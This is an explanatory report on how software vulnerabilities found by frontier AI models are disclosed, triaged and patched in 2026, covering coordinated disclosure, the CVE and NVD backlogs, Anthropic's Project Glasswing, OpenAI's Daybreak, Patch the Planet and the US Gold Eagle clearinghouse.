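# Government and industry platforms for sharing software vulnerabilities found by frontier AI

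## How a software flaw gets from its finder to a fix

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that someone could use to break its security. In 2026 the most capable AI models, called frontier models, began to find flaws faster than people could check and repair them. Governments and companies responded with shared platforms that collect the findings, merge duplicates, rank what remains and pass on the fixes. The best known is Gold Eagle, which the US government launched in July 2026. Companies and open-source groups run others, and the European Union and China have made some reporting compulsory. All of these arrangements build on an older system for handling flaws, which developed when humans found the flaws and there were far fewer reports.

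### One invented flaw, step by step

Suppose a small open-source library, a piece of reusable code that anyone may read and copy, turns image files into pixels. Two volunteers, known as its maintainers, look after it. Hundreds of products contain a copy, including the viewer a hospital's doctors use to look at scans.

A researcher feeds the library damaged images and notices a crash. Each image file includes its width, which the library uses to decide how much memory to set aside. A file with a false width makes the library write past the end of that memory, and an attacker who chose the data carefully could take over the program that opened the picture. The flaw is now a zero-day, meaning that no fix exists because nobody who could write one knows about it.

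The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and tells the public once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Publishing at once would alert attackers before anyone could repair the flaw, and keeping quiet would leave it unfixed for the next finder, who may exploit it. The deadline is there because a maker without one may never fix the flaw. So the researcher sends the maintainers a description and a sample image that triggers the crash.

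The maintainers then have to validate the report by reproducing the crash, working out which versions are affected and judging whether an attacker could do worse than crash the program. This takes skilled time even when the report is wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, closed the project's reward scheme for bug reports in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were swamping the team, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

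In our invented example, the reported flaw is real, and the maintainers patch it by adding one line that rejects any image with an impossible width. This fixes the original project, known as upstream, but not the copies inside other products. Each vendor still has to build the new version into its own product, test the result and ship an update. To give vendors time, the maintainers warn the ones they know of and agree on a release date with them, and everyone keeps the flaw secret until then, an arrangement called an embargo. Including more vendors raises the risk of a leak, but any vendor left out starts work late. Open-source projects normally develop in public, so they must also find somewhere private to keep the patch until the release date.

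Two volunteers may not know who uses their code, or may not answer their mail. The finder can then turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates disclosure between finders and makers. It does so through a web platform called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, where those involved can discuss a case. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors VINCE and directs reporters to it. On the web page for CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency sets out its own part in five steps:

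1. It collects reports, validates them and catalogues them.
2. It assesses the technical details and the risk with the vendor.
3. It works with the vendor on a patch or other remedy.
4. It leaves affected users time to apply the remedy.
5. It publishes a record and an advisory.

If a vendor does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after the first attempt at contact, whether or not a patch exists. People who report a flaw can stay anonymous, though this limits their part in the discussion. CISA exempts reports that arrive this way from the Vulnerability Equities Process, in which US agencies weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own use.

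On the agreed day, the project releases the new version, the vendors ship their updates, and a public record gives the flaw an identifier. The operator, here the hospital's IT staff, then has to update the viewer. Until they do, a doctor who opens an image that exploits the flaw is as exposed as before.

### Attackers read patches too

The patch leaves the hospital worse off in one respect, because it shows where the flaw was. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of the library and see the added line. That line checks the width, so an attacker can infer that the old version doesn't. Making an image that exploits the flaw then takes little more work. With closed software, attackers use the same method but have to compare compiled programs, which is harder.

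AI now speeds up the comparison of vulnerable software versions with corrected ones, according to Sergey Belyaev, an analyst at the Russian security firm Solar. He concludes in CNews' *ГК «Солар»: на фоне развития ИИ число выявленных уязвимостей в III квартале* (2026) that putting off updates is getting riskier. Solar sells security products, so it has an interest in giving this advice, but some cases fit it. The security firm VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a controller for supermarket refrigeration. Its decoy devices recorded the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US national database, Clubic reports. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the controller in March, so operators could only take it off the open internet and plan to replace it.

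Installing every patch at once also carries risk. Microsoft 365 went down for about 80% of its customers on 12 and 13 November 2026, and Microsoft traced the failure to a bug in a July software update that appeared only under heavier load than the original tests had applied. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes the outage and warns against putting patches on working systems before they pass a test on less important ones. A hospital has more reason than most organizations to follow that advice, but while its staff test a patch, attackers already have it and the hospital has not installed it. No arrangement for sharing flaws removes that conflict.

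### The public channels before 2026

Besides VINCE, which handles flaws before publication, three public lists deal with them afterwards.

The oldest is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that gives each publicly known flaw an identifier so that vendors and users can be sure they mean the same one. The non-profit MITRE launched it in 1999 with federal sponsorship, according to MeriTalk's *CISA unveils roadmap to modernize CVE program*, and CISA is its sole sponsor. Entries also come from numbering authorities, organisations that may assign identifiers and publish records. There were 502 of them by the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

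A CVE record alone can contain little detail. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the National Vulnerability Database, which dates from 2005. The database takes in each record within about an hour of publication, according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*, and its analysts may then add a severity score and a list of affected products. These annotations let software match a flaw to a machine. Without a product list, the hospital's scanning tool may be unable to link the image flaw to the hospital's viewer.

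CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the shortest of the lists, holds only flaws that attackers have already used. It is a reasonable place to start for an operator without enough staff to apply every patch.

### What the flood did to them

CVE identifiers are an unreliable way to count the vulnerabilities published in 2026, because numbering authorities reserve identifiers in advance and many never lead to a published record. For example, the one flaw in Microsoft's November updates that attackers were already exploiting was numbered CVE-2026-124194, although only about 100,000 records had been published that year by then.

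By mid-November 2026, the number of CVE records published that year had passed the figures forecast in February, April, June and September. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, predicted a median of 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). In April Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, counted 174 records a day, against 132 in 2025, and expected 70,135 for the year. FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 in June. *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (gHale, 2026) reports that a CISA white paper cited a forecast of 96,000 in September. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records on 13 November and that the counting site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 in all of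 2025.

CVE.ICU's figure works out to about 308 records a day since January. CISA's paper put the total at just over 67,000 on 18 September. If the two counts are comparable, the pace rose to an average of more than 500 a day over the next eight weeks.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching, though VulnCheck issues identifiers itself and so is not a neutral observer. The case is weaker for the early months of the year. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found 6,420 more records by the end of April than FIRST had forecast, and attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly expanded their publishing. Some of the new entries were old flaws that nobody had catalogued before. That does not explain the summer, when software makers were fixing far more flaws in their own products. Google fixed 433 flaws in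 one July update of its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and had found 401 of the 433 itself, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026).

Attackers use about 1.4% of these flaws, according to VulnCheck, and that share is steady. Because the total has doubled, a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws, and VulnCheck has added 1,363 to its list of them this year. CISA's separate list showed no rise as of July. The two lists leave it unclear whether operators face more danger or only more reports to process, but either way someone has to pick out the few flaws that matter.

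NIST used to annotate every vulnerability record, but it no longer tries to. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts annotated nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. In April, NIST (2026) announced that it would annotate only records that meet its priority criteria, which are based on potential for widespread impact, and list the rest as "lowest priority". It also set aside the backlog that had been building since early 2024, which contained nothing from CISA's list of exploited flaws because NIST had always handled those first. Users can email NIST to request annotation of a particular record.

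*Two Months In* (2026) counts 13,441 new records published between 15 April and 15 June. NIST analysed 6,759 of them, did not schedule 5,099 for annotation, and had scheduled but not yet reached the other 1,583. It was analysing roughly 40,000 records a year, about the same pace as in 2025, but this was not enough to cover all the new records.

The Commerce Department's inspector general reviewed the database and in May reported significant operational and governance failures, according to ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026). In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the database, with answers due by 13 October. NIST is also building an AI tool, V-etalon, to help with annotation, according to its *Shaping the NVD for the Future*.

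The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, goes further than automation and proposes a global successor to the CVE programme in *CVE at a Crossroads*, its blueprint for the next 25 years (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025). The United States has always funded the programme alone, and the institute argues that other countries should share the funding and operational work, under more inclusive and transparent governance. The argument has some force because the programme nearly lost its US funding in 2025, though a CISA official said in April 2026 that the money was secure. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek also answered NIST's August call with four structural changes to rebuild the CVE ecosystem, arguing that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing flaws.

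Better governance and broader funding would make the catalogue more stable, but would do little for the two volunteers, whose problems start weeks before the catalogue has any record of the flaw.

### Four jobs for a clearinghouse

A clearinghouse is a central body that receives findings from many sources, checks and sorts them, and passes them to people who can act on them. It can do four jobs, and the platforms in the following sections differ mainly in which of these they attempt.

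Intake means receiving reports in one place and getting them to the right people. In the invented case, the researcher did this by email, with VINCE as a fallback. Intake is the easiest job to centralise but the least useful on its own, because maintainers who receive unchecked reports faster still have to check them.

Validation and deduplication mean confirming that a flaw is real and merging reports of the same one. This stage is short of people. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), AI can find more flaws than analysts can verify, coordinate and patch. Secrecy also makes deduplication harder. A shared CVE identifier shows that two reports concern the same flaw, but under embargo two finders may not know about each other, and the maintainers then receive two differently worded reports of it. Only a body that sees unpublished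 reports from both finders can merge them before they reach the maintainers.

Ranking flaws means deciding which to fix first. The public lists do this late, because severity scores come with or after publication and CISA adds a flaw to its list only after it has been used in an attack. In June CISA dropped fixed deadlines for patching and told organisations to start with flaws under attack and machines reachable from the internet. A clearinghouse could rank flaws earlier, while they are still secret, if it knew where the affected code runs.

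Distributing a fix means getting the patch from the original project into every product that copied the code, and then onto the machines that run those products. None of the older channels was responsible for this. The hospital can learn from CVE, the national database or CISA's list that a fix exists, but the vendor still has to build it into the viewer, and the hospital's staff still have to find time to install it.

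## Project Glasswing and Daybreak: AI developers as the source of findings

By its own count, Anthropic (2026), the US company that makes the Claude models, had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026. Maintainers had fixed 629 of them. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI both look for flaws themselves and decide who else may use the models that find them, so their rules shape much of what any clearinghouse could receive.

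### Early access to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company would not release to the public. Anthropic had concluded that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and wanted the makers of important software to fix their flaws before then.

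Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for running the model, after which participants would pay. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the criterion that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic, and adds that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

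In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider scheme with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as checking reported flaws and analysing malware. Individuals, including open-source maintainers, can apply for it, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks and exploit writing, and is open only to organisations, with at most 75 people in each. Specialized Access allows testing of systems like power grids and interbank transfers, for at most 25 people. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier with the US government, and the Glasswing members are moving into it. All applicants must prove their identity, and most must let Anthropic retain their data to watch for misuse.

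The hospital in the example would probably never prompt Mythos itself. It might instead use a product built on the model, an approach that Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes. Users of such a product might receive a list of suggested patches, but they cannot ask the model for an exploit.

### Daybreak and Patch the Planet

OpenAI began with a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosened its models' restrictions for vetted security workers. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) previewed a model built for security work in May 2026, and OpenAI launched Daybreak, its counterpart to Glasswing, the same month. Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the restrictions on OpenAI's general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives access to its specialised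 models.

The tiers differ greatly because ordinary models refuse many requests that a defender and an attacker would word identically. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of advanced requests in the company's tests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits, while the general model it is built on completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. Individuals can normally apply only for Blue. Organisations with Red still need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, and OpenAI tells applicants that no purchase or contract guarantees access.

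Patch the Planet, which OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched on 22 June, provides open-source projects with engineers as well as AI models. An engineer first asks the maintainers which parts of the code worry them, then spends a week using OpenAI's models to search the code for flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that engineers reproduce every finding, remove duplicates and reassess the severity before the maintainers see anything. The engineers also write patches to suit each project's preferences, and the maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws. The first participants included curl, whose maintainer had ended its bug bounty five months earlier because of bad AI-generated reports.

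### Nineteen days without the strongest Claude models

Defenders who depend on a developer's model can lose it at short notice, and in June 2026 some did. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that suspended all access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview) and Fable 5 (a version for the general public with safeguards that block much security work). Anthropic then disabled customer access, as Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* recounts, and the models stayed offline until 1 July.

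The interruption was sudden but did limited harm. Maintainers could keep fixing flaws without the model that had found them. The directive named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it did not affect Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, which then ran on older models. Anthropic had announced Fable 5 only three days before the directive, so few people can have built much on it. The interruption mainly hurt teams that wanted Mythos 5 to search their code or write and check fixes. They lost 19 days at a time when Anthropic was predicting that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

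Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* points out that OpenAI expanded Daybreak during the gap. Teams that OpenAI had already vetted could therefore switch to Daybreak, while others would have had to apply first. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that it had restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations", wording that does not cover the foreign partners it had invited a month before. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter that follows vulnerability disclosure, objected that the government was regulating researchers' tools through "a process they cannot see or comment on".

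### What participants must do with what they find

Neither company requires participants to put their findings into a common pool. At the launch of Glasswing, partners agreed to share information with each other "to the extent they're able", but their agreements contained confidentiality terms that kept findings inside the programme. Anthropic relaxed these terms in May, and partners may now pass findings to regulators, industry groups, maintainers or the public at their own discretion, provided they follow responsible disclosure, according to Quartz (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said that partners had asked for the confidentiality, as reported in ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. The access rules on OpenAI's help page cover which systems a participant may test and include no duty to share findings.

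Each company has a disclosure policy for flaws it finds itself. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises that a human researcher will generally confirm a flaw before the company reports it, that reports will include a candidate patch where possible, and that it will agree on a pace with projects that face large numbers of reports. Until the end of 2026, Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also requires an engineer to review each report, but OpenAI usually makes a flaw public only when the vendor or maintainer agrees.

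### The disclosure dashboard

Anthropic publishes running totals for its own search of open-source software. The totals exclude flaws that Glasswing partners found in their products. Each finding starts as a candidate, meaning any flaw Claude suspects. Some candidates reach the maintainers after one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, rates its severity and writes the report. Anthropic sends others directly without that independent check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for raw findings.

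| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched in the original project | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six of the total, and judged 6,009 (94%) to be real. That rate is somewhat generous because it includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The model is less reliable at rating severity. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and reviewers had then checked. The reviewers judged 1,587 to be real, but only 1,094 (62%) to be high or critical. A maintainer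 who sorted reports by the model's rating would spend much of their time on less severe bugs.

In July, Katie Moussouris, co-author of the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, wrote in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that maintainers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid reports and that Anthropic's dashboard had not changed since 22 May. Both numbers match the dashboard's text from that date, which Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. "Valid" is too strong, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the reports without outside review. Moussouris also gives a figure of 27 fixes, which conflicts with the 97 and probably comes from the list of individual findings further down the dashboard.

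The complaint that Anthropic had stopped updating its page was correct. Garrity (2026), of the security firm VulnCheck, found no updates to the list of findings between 22 May and late August. The figure of 97 was therefore two months old when Moussouris used it, and nobody outside Anthropic could tell how many fixes had followed. The share has since doubled but remains low, even allowing for the fact that some reports are recent and that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

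Anthropic's totals also fell once, when three figures on the November page, including the number of flaws reported, were lower than in October. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of others that Anthropic had found. If one company with a single database can send maintainers the same bug twice, two companies working under separate embargoes are likely to do it more often.

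The partners' own totals are much larger but harder to check. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 flaws, including those from Anthropic's open-source scanning, have so far been rated critical or high. The numbers come from a survey of a limited group of partners, and Anthropic thinks the real impact is at least five times higher. The dashboard gives no patch rate for any of these flaws.

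### Why fixes lag behind findings

Human checking is the first limit. Anthropic calls independent review the rate-limiting step, and in May it held 827 confirmed severe flaws that it had not yet reported. The search is also getting cheaper. The price of Anthropic's strongest security model fell by about two thirds between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2, but the cost of a skilled reviewer's day has not fallen to match. Delay is also dangerous because other people with AI tools will find many of the same bugs. VulnCheck asks how many of these bugs attackers will have exploited before Anthropic reports them.

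One response is to skip the review. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that emails AI-generated findings straight to projects that opt in. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), professional testers checked 97 severe findings from an early version, accepted 85, marked 11 as real but already known or repeated, and rejected one. In the same article, Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said that a report with a working exploit lets an engineer verify the flaw right away. This is good evidence that the models need less checking than they did. However, the service is meant for teams that already keep up with their verified reports, so the two volunteers in the example would be poor candidates.

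Maintainers' capacity is the next limit. About 1,450 of the 5,087 reports had drawn no reply by November. Some maintainers who replied told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and a few asked it to slow down. Even with an attentive maintainer, a severe bug took an average of two weeks to patch in the spring, because someone has to design a fix that suits the project, test that it breaks nothing else and release it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the original project has released the fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

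Organisations that own their code and pay people to maintain it patch flaws faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who does the fixing, because open-source patches usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues that disclosing flaws without attending to the health of the projects that receive them is likely to fail. The companies' spending only partly answers that criticism, because model credits do not give maintainers the human time they mostly lack. Anthropic has given open-source security groups $4 million in cash, compared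 with up to $100 million in model credits for Glasswing and a further $35 million in credits for open-source work.

### What AI-written patches have changed

AI has made writing fixes much faster. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos to draft patches, and Claude Security suggests a patch with each finding, which a human must approve before it is applied.

The best public evidence comes from Patch the Planet. In its first week it produced 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). By early November Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and written patches for 679 of them. Maintainers had merged 472 of the patches, or about 70%, and the other 207 were waiting for a decision. This means 23% of all reported issues had a merged fix. That is nearly twice the rate on Anthropic's dashboard, but the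 comparison is loose because Patch the Planet works with projects that asked for help, and its issues may be less serious. Trail of Bits also does not separate the code that models wrote from the code that its engineers wrote.

One maintainer, in a comment that Trail of Bits chose to publish, said the patches worked and "only needed minor tweaks on our side". Two thirds of the issues still had no patch, even with skilled engineers using OpenAI's best security models. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Trail of Bits has published tools that let AI agents check for this.

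Anthropic cites faster fixing as one reason to shorten its disclosure deadlines. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the deadline will drop from 90 days to 30 for high and critical ones and 45 for the rest, with 14 more days for maintainers who are making progress. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, will also move to 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's other reason is that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so flaws no longer stay secret for 90 days. In May, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that an OpenAI model had found, two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. OpenAI says the patch prompted five of the six teams entered against Firefox to withdraw. Several of them had presumably found the same flaw, which supports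 Anthropic's reasoning.

Critics doubt that maintainers can keep up. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warned that after Project Zero's change maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". Both sides have a point, since a shorter deadline gives attackers less time to rediscover a flaw but does not help maintainers write patches. Anthropic's conduct suggests that 90 days was already tight, since it has granted an extra 30 days on severe bugs that have passed the current deadline.

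### What the developers gain and what they withhold

The security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, but his *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) gives no test results to support that denial. In Anthropic's favor, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. Those tests measure attacking skill, so they do not settle whether cheaper models would have found most of the same bugs.

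The programmes also help the companies justify releasing strong models. Anthropic had said it would offer models of this class widely only once it had strong enough safeguards, and it describes Glasswing as a window for defenders to fix flaws before such models spread. The programmes give the companies a say in the rules, too. Anthropic promised recommendations on disclosure and on standards for regulated industries, and it was discussing Mythos with US officials when it launched Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies, which also sell to defenders, as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders get the best tools.

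Both companies withhold most details of the flaws they find. OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in "a popular operating system kernel" but did not name the system, and Anthropic withholds the project and type of each flaw until its disclosure window closes. This secrecy protects users while a fix is pending, but Schneier objects that outsiders must take the totals on trust in the meantime.

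Anthropic's partial answer is a ledger, which had 7,349 entries in November. Each entry is a hash, a short string computed from the full description of a flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the string, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the description has not changed. The ledger cannot help identify duplicate reports, because each description includes Anthropic's own identifier, title and wording. Another finder's report of the same bug would produce an entirely different string. Matching two unpublished reports still requires somebody who can read both. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that in the medium term an independent body linking companies and governments might be the ideal place for the work.

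## Gold Eagle: the US government's clearinghouse

Eight weeks after Anthropic made that suggestion, President Trump ordered the US government to set up a clearinghouse, which opened in July 2026 as Gold Eagle. Anthropic had imagined an independent body, but federal agencies run Gold Eagle, and participation is voluntary for companies.

### The mandate, phrase by phrase

Gold Eagle's mandate is a single sentence, section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The White House published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

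- "Within 30 days" set a deadline of 2 July. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July.
- The Secretary of the Treasury must form it "in consultation with" three others: the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity; the Pentagon, through its National Security Agency (NSA); and the Department of Homeland Security, through CISA. Treasury decides, and the agencies with most of the technical experience advise.
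- "In voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure" means that nobody has to join. The sentence does not mention open-source maintainers, who would have to write many of the fixes.
- "Coordinates and deconflicts scanning" means arranging who searches which software, so that participants do not repeat each other's work.
- "Discovers and validates" covers two jobs, searching for flaws and checking that they are real. The government is therefore supposed to look for flaws itself.
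- "Coordinates and prioritizes remediation and distribution of vulnerability patches" means ranking the flaws and getting the fixes to the people who need them.

Trump's order provided no money for any of this. It is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the only funding step in the same section told the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could go to developers of AI tools for detecting flaws. The order also gave no one the power to make vendors fix flaws.

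### Who does what

The White House (2026) announced on 14 July that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws. It listed unnamed "open-source software partners" among the participants, which goes beyond the order. It also said the system uses "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", which suggests that the agencies received no new money for it.

On a press call that day, officials said that Treasury houses the clearinghouse, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the federally funded research centre that includes CERT/CC, helped build the intake, and VINCE was to be the hub where people work on cases. Engineers from government and industry would rank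 the flaws and help to fix them, and Anthropic's Mythos would be one of the models searching for new ones. Administrators were still building the system for passing findings to the people affected without leaks. A senior official said the effort relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects firms that share threat information and was then due to expire in September.

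At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CISA has since said it helps run the clearinghouse. The Pentagon's role is the least clear. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, promised "a wartime footing" at the launch, but officials have not explained what his staff or the NSA do for Gold Eagle. The order gives the NSA one well-defined job, under a different scheme. The agency decides which AI models are powerful enough for developers to offer them to the government for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

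CISA's fact sheet of 14 August was more concrete and more modest than the July announcements. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the agency calling Gold Eagle "a software capability" for taking in, validating and deduplicating AI-generated reports. The order had not mentioned deduplication. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CISA presents Gold Eagle as an additional channel that supplements rather than replaces VINCE and the work of private organisations. Soon after the launch, Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, had called Gold Eagle "a coordination process wearing a technical system's clothes" (quoted in Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative*, 2026), but by mid-August there was a technical system, at least for sorting reports.

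### The route of one report

Gold Eagle is for AI-generated reports in bulk. A researcher who found the flaw in the invented image library by hand and wanted CISA's help would not need it. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says CISA's guidance in August was to continue using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure". Suppose instead that an AI company finds the flaw while scanning thousands of projects.

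The agencies have not published who may send findings to Gold Eagle or in what format. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* (2026) noted after the launch that the system was not open to the public, while WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, told its members they could apply by email. Bulk reports need a different channel from CERT/CC's ordinary web form, the *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. It has boxes for the product, the version, the conditions for an attack and a description of up to 20,000 characters, and accepts one attachment of up to 10 megabytes. A form can cover several flaws only if they affect the same product, so Anthropic's reports to open-source projects would have taken at least 680 forms, one for each project.

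Paul Ruggiero of SEI told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would then use automation and AI to analyse and rank the reports before passing them to CERT/CC. If another participant had already reported the image flaw, the system should merge the two reports at this stage. The agencies have not said which models sort the reports, how often those models reject a real flaw, or whether the sender finds out when that happens.

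A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE. This step is much better documented because it predates Gold Eagle. CERT/CC does not take on every case. It considers, among other things, whether the vendor has not replied for about two weeks, whether the flaw affects several vendors, and whether it could cause nationwide damage. The image flaw would qualify even if the two volunteers answered at once, because hundreds of products contain their code. For the cases that CISA handles, analysts at Idaho National Laboratory look for an existing CVE record or an earlier case, open a new case if they find neither, and put the reporter in touch with the vendor. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) described this manual work in May, two months before Gold Eagle launched.

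The case then goes through CISA's usual steps, from the vendor's fix to publication. CISA says its disclosure programme still follows its established standards, so the 45-day limit for unresponsive vendors presumably applies to Gold Eagle's cases too.

It is unclear whether Gold Eagle's reports now go to CISA's team, to CERT/CC, or to both. The August description of Gold Eagle had its cases opening in VINCE and going to CERT/CC's analysts. On 17 September, CISA launched VINCE-NT, a new version of VINCE that it hosts and manages itself. Carnegie Mellon had hosted the original since 2020. CISA planned to move its active cases to the new platform within weeks. Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT, though people can still reach CERT/CC through the old portal. Neither CERT/CC's notice about the change nor SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system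 revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) mentions Gold Eagle.

The new platform should at least suit flaws like this one. CISA promises better triage, more automation in publishing advisories and stronger support for cases that involve many parties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). SC Media asked the agency how the automation works but had received no answer by the time it published.

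The final step would be to get the patched library into the hospital's viewer. Officials have described no working system for that.

### Deconfliction reaches only the participants

The senior official on the July press call promised that participants would stop wasting resources "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities". Such duplication happens even within one company, as Anthropic has sent maintainers duplicates of its own findings. Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the security testing firm Cobalt, points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that duplicate scanning takes up time analysts could spend on fixes.

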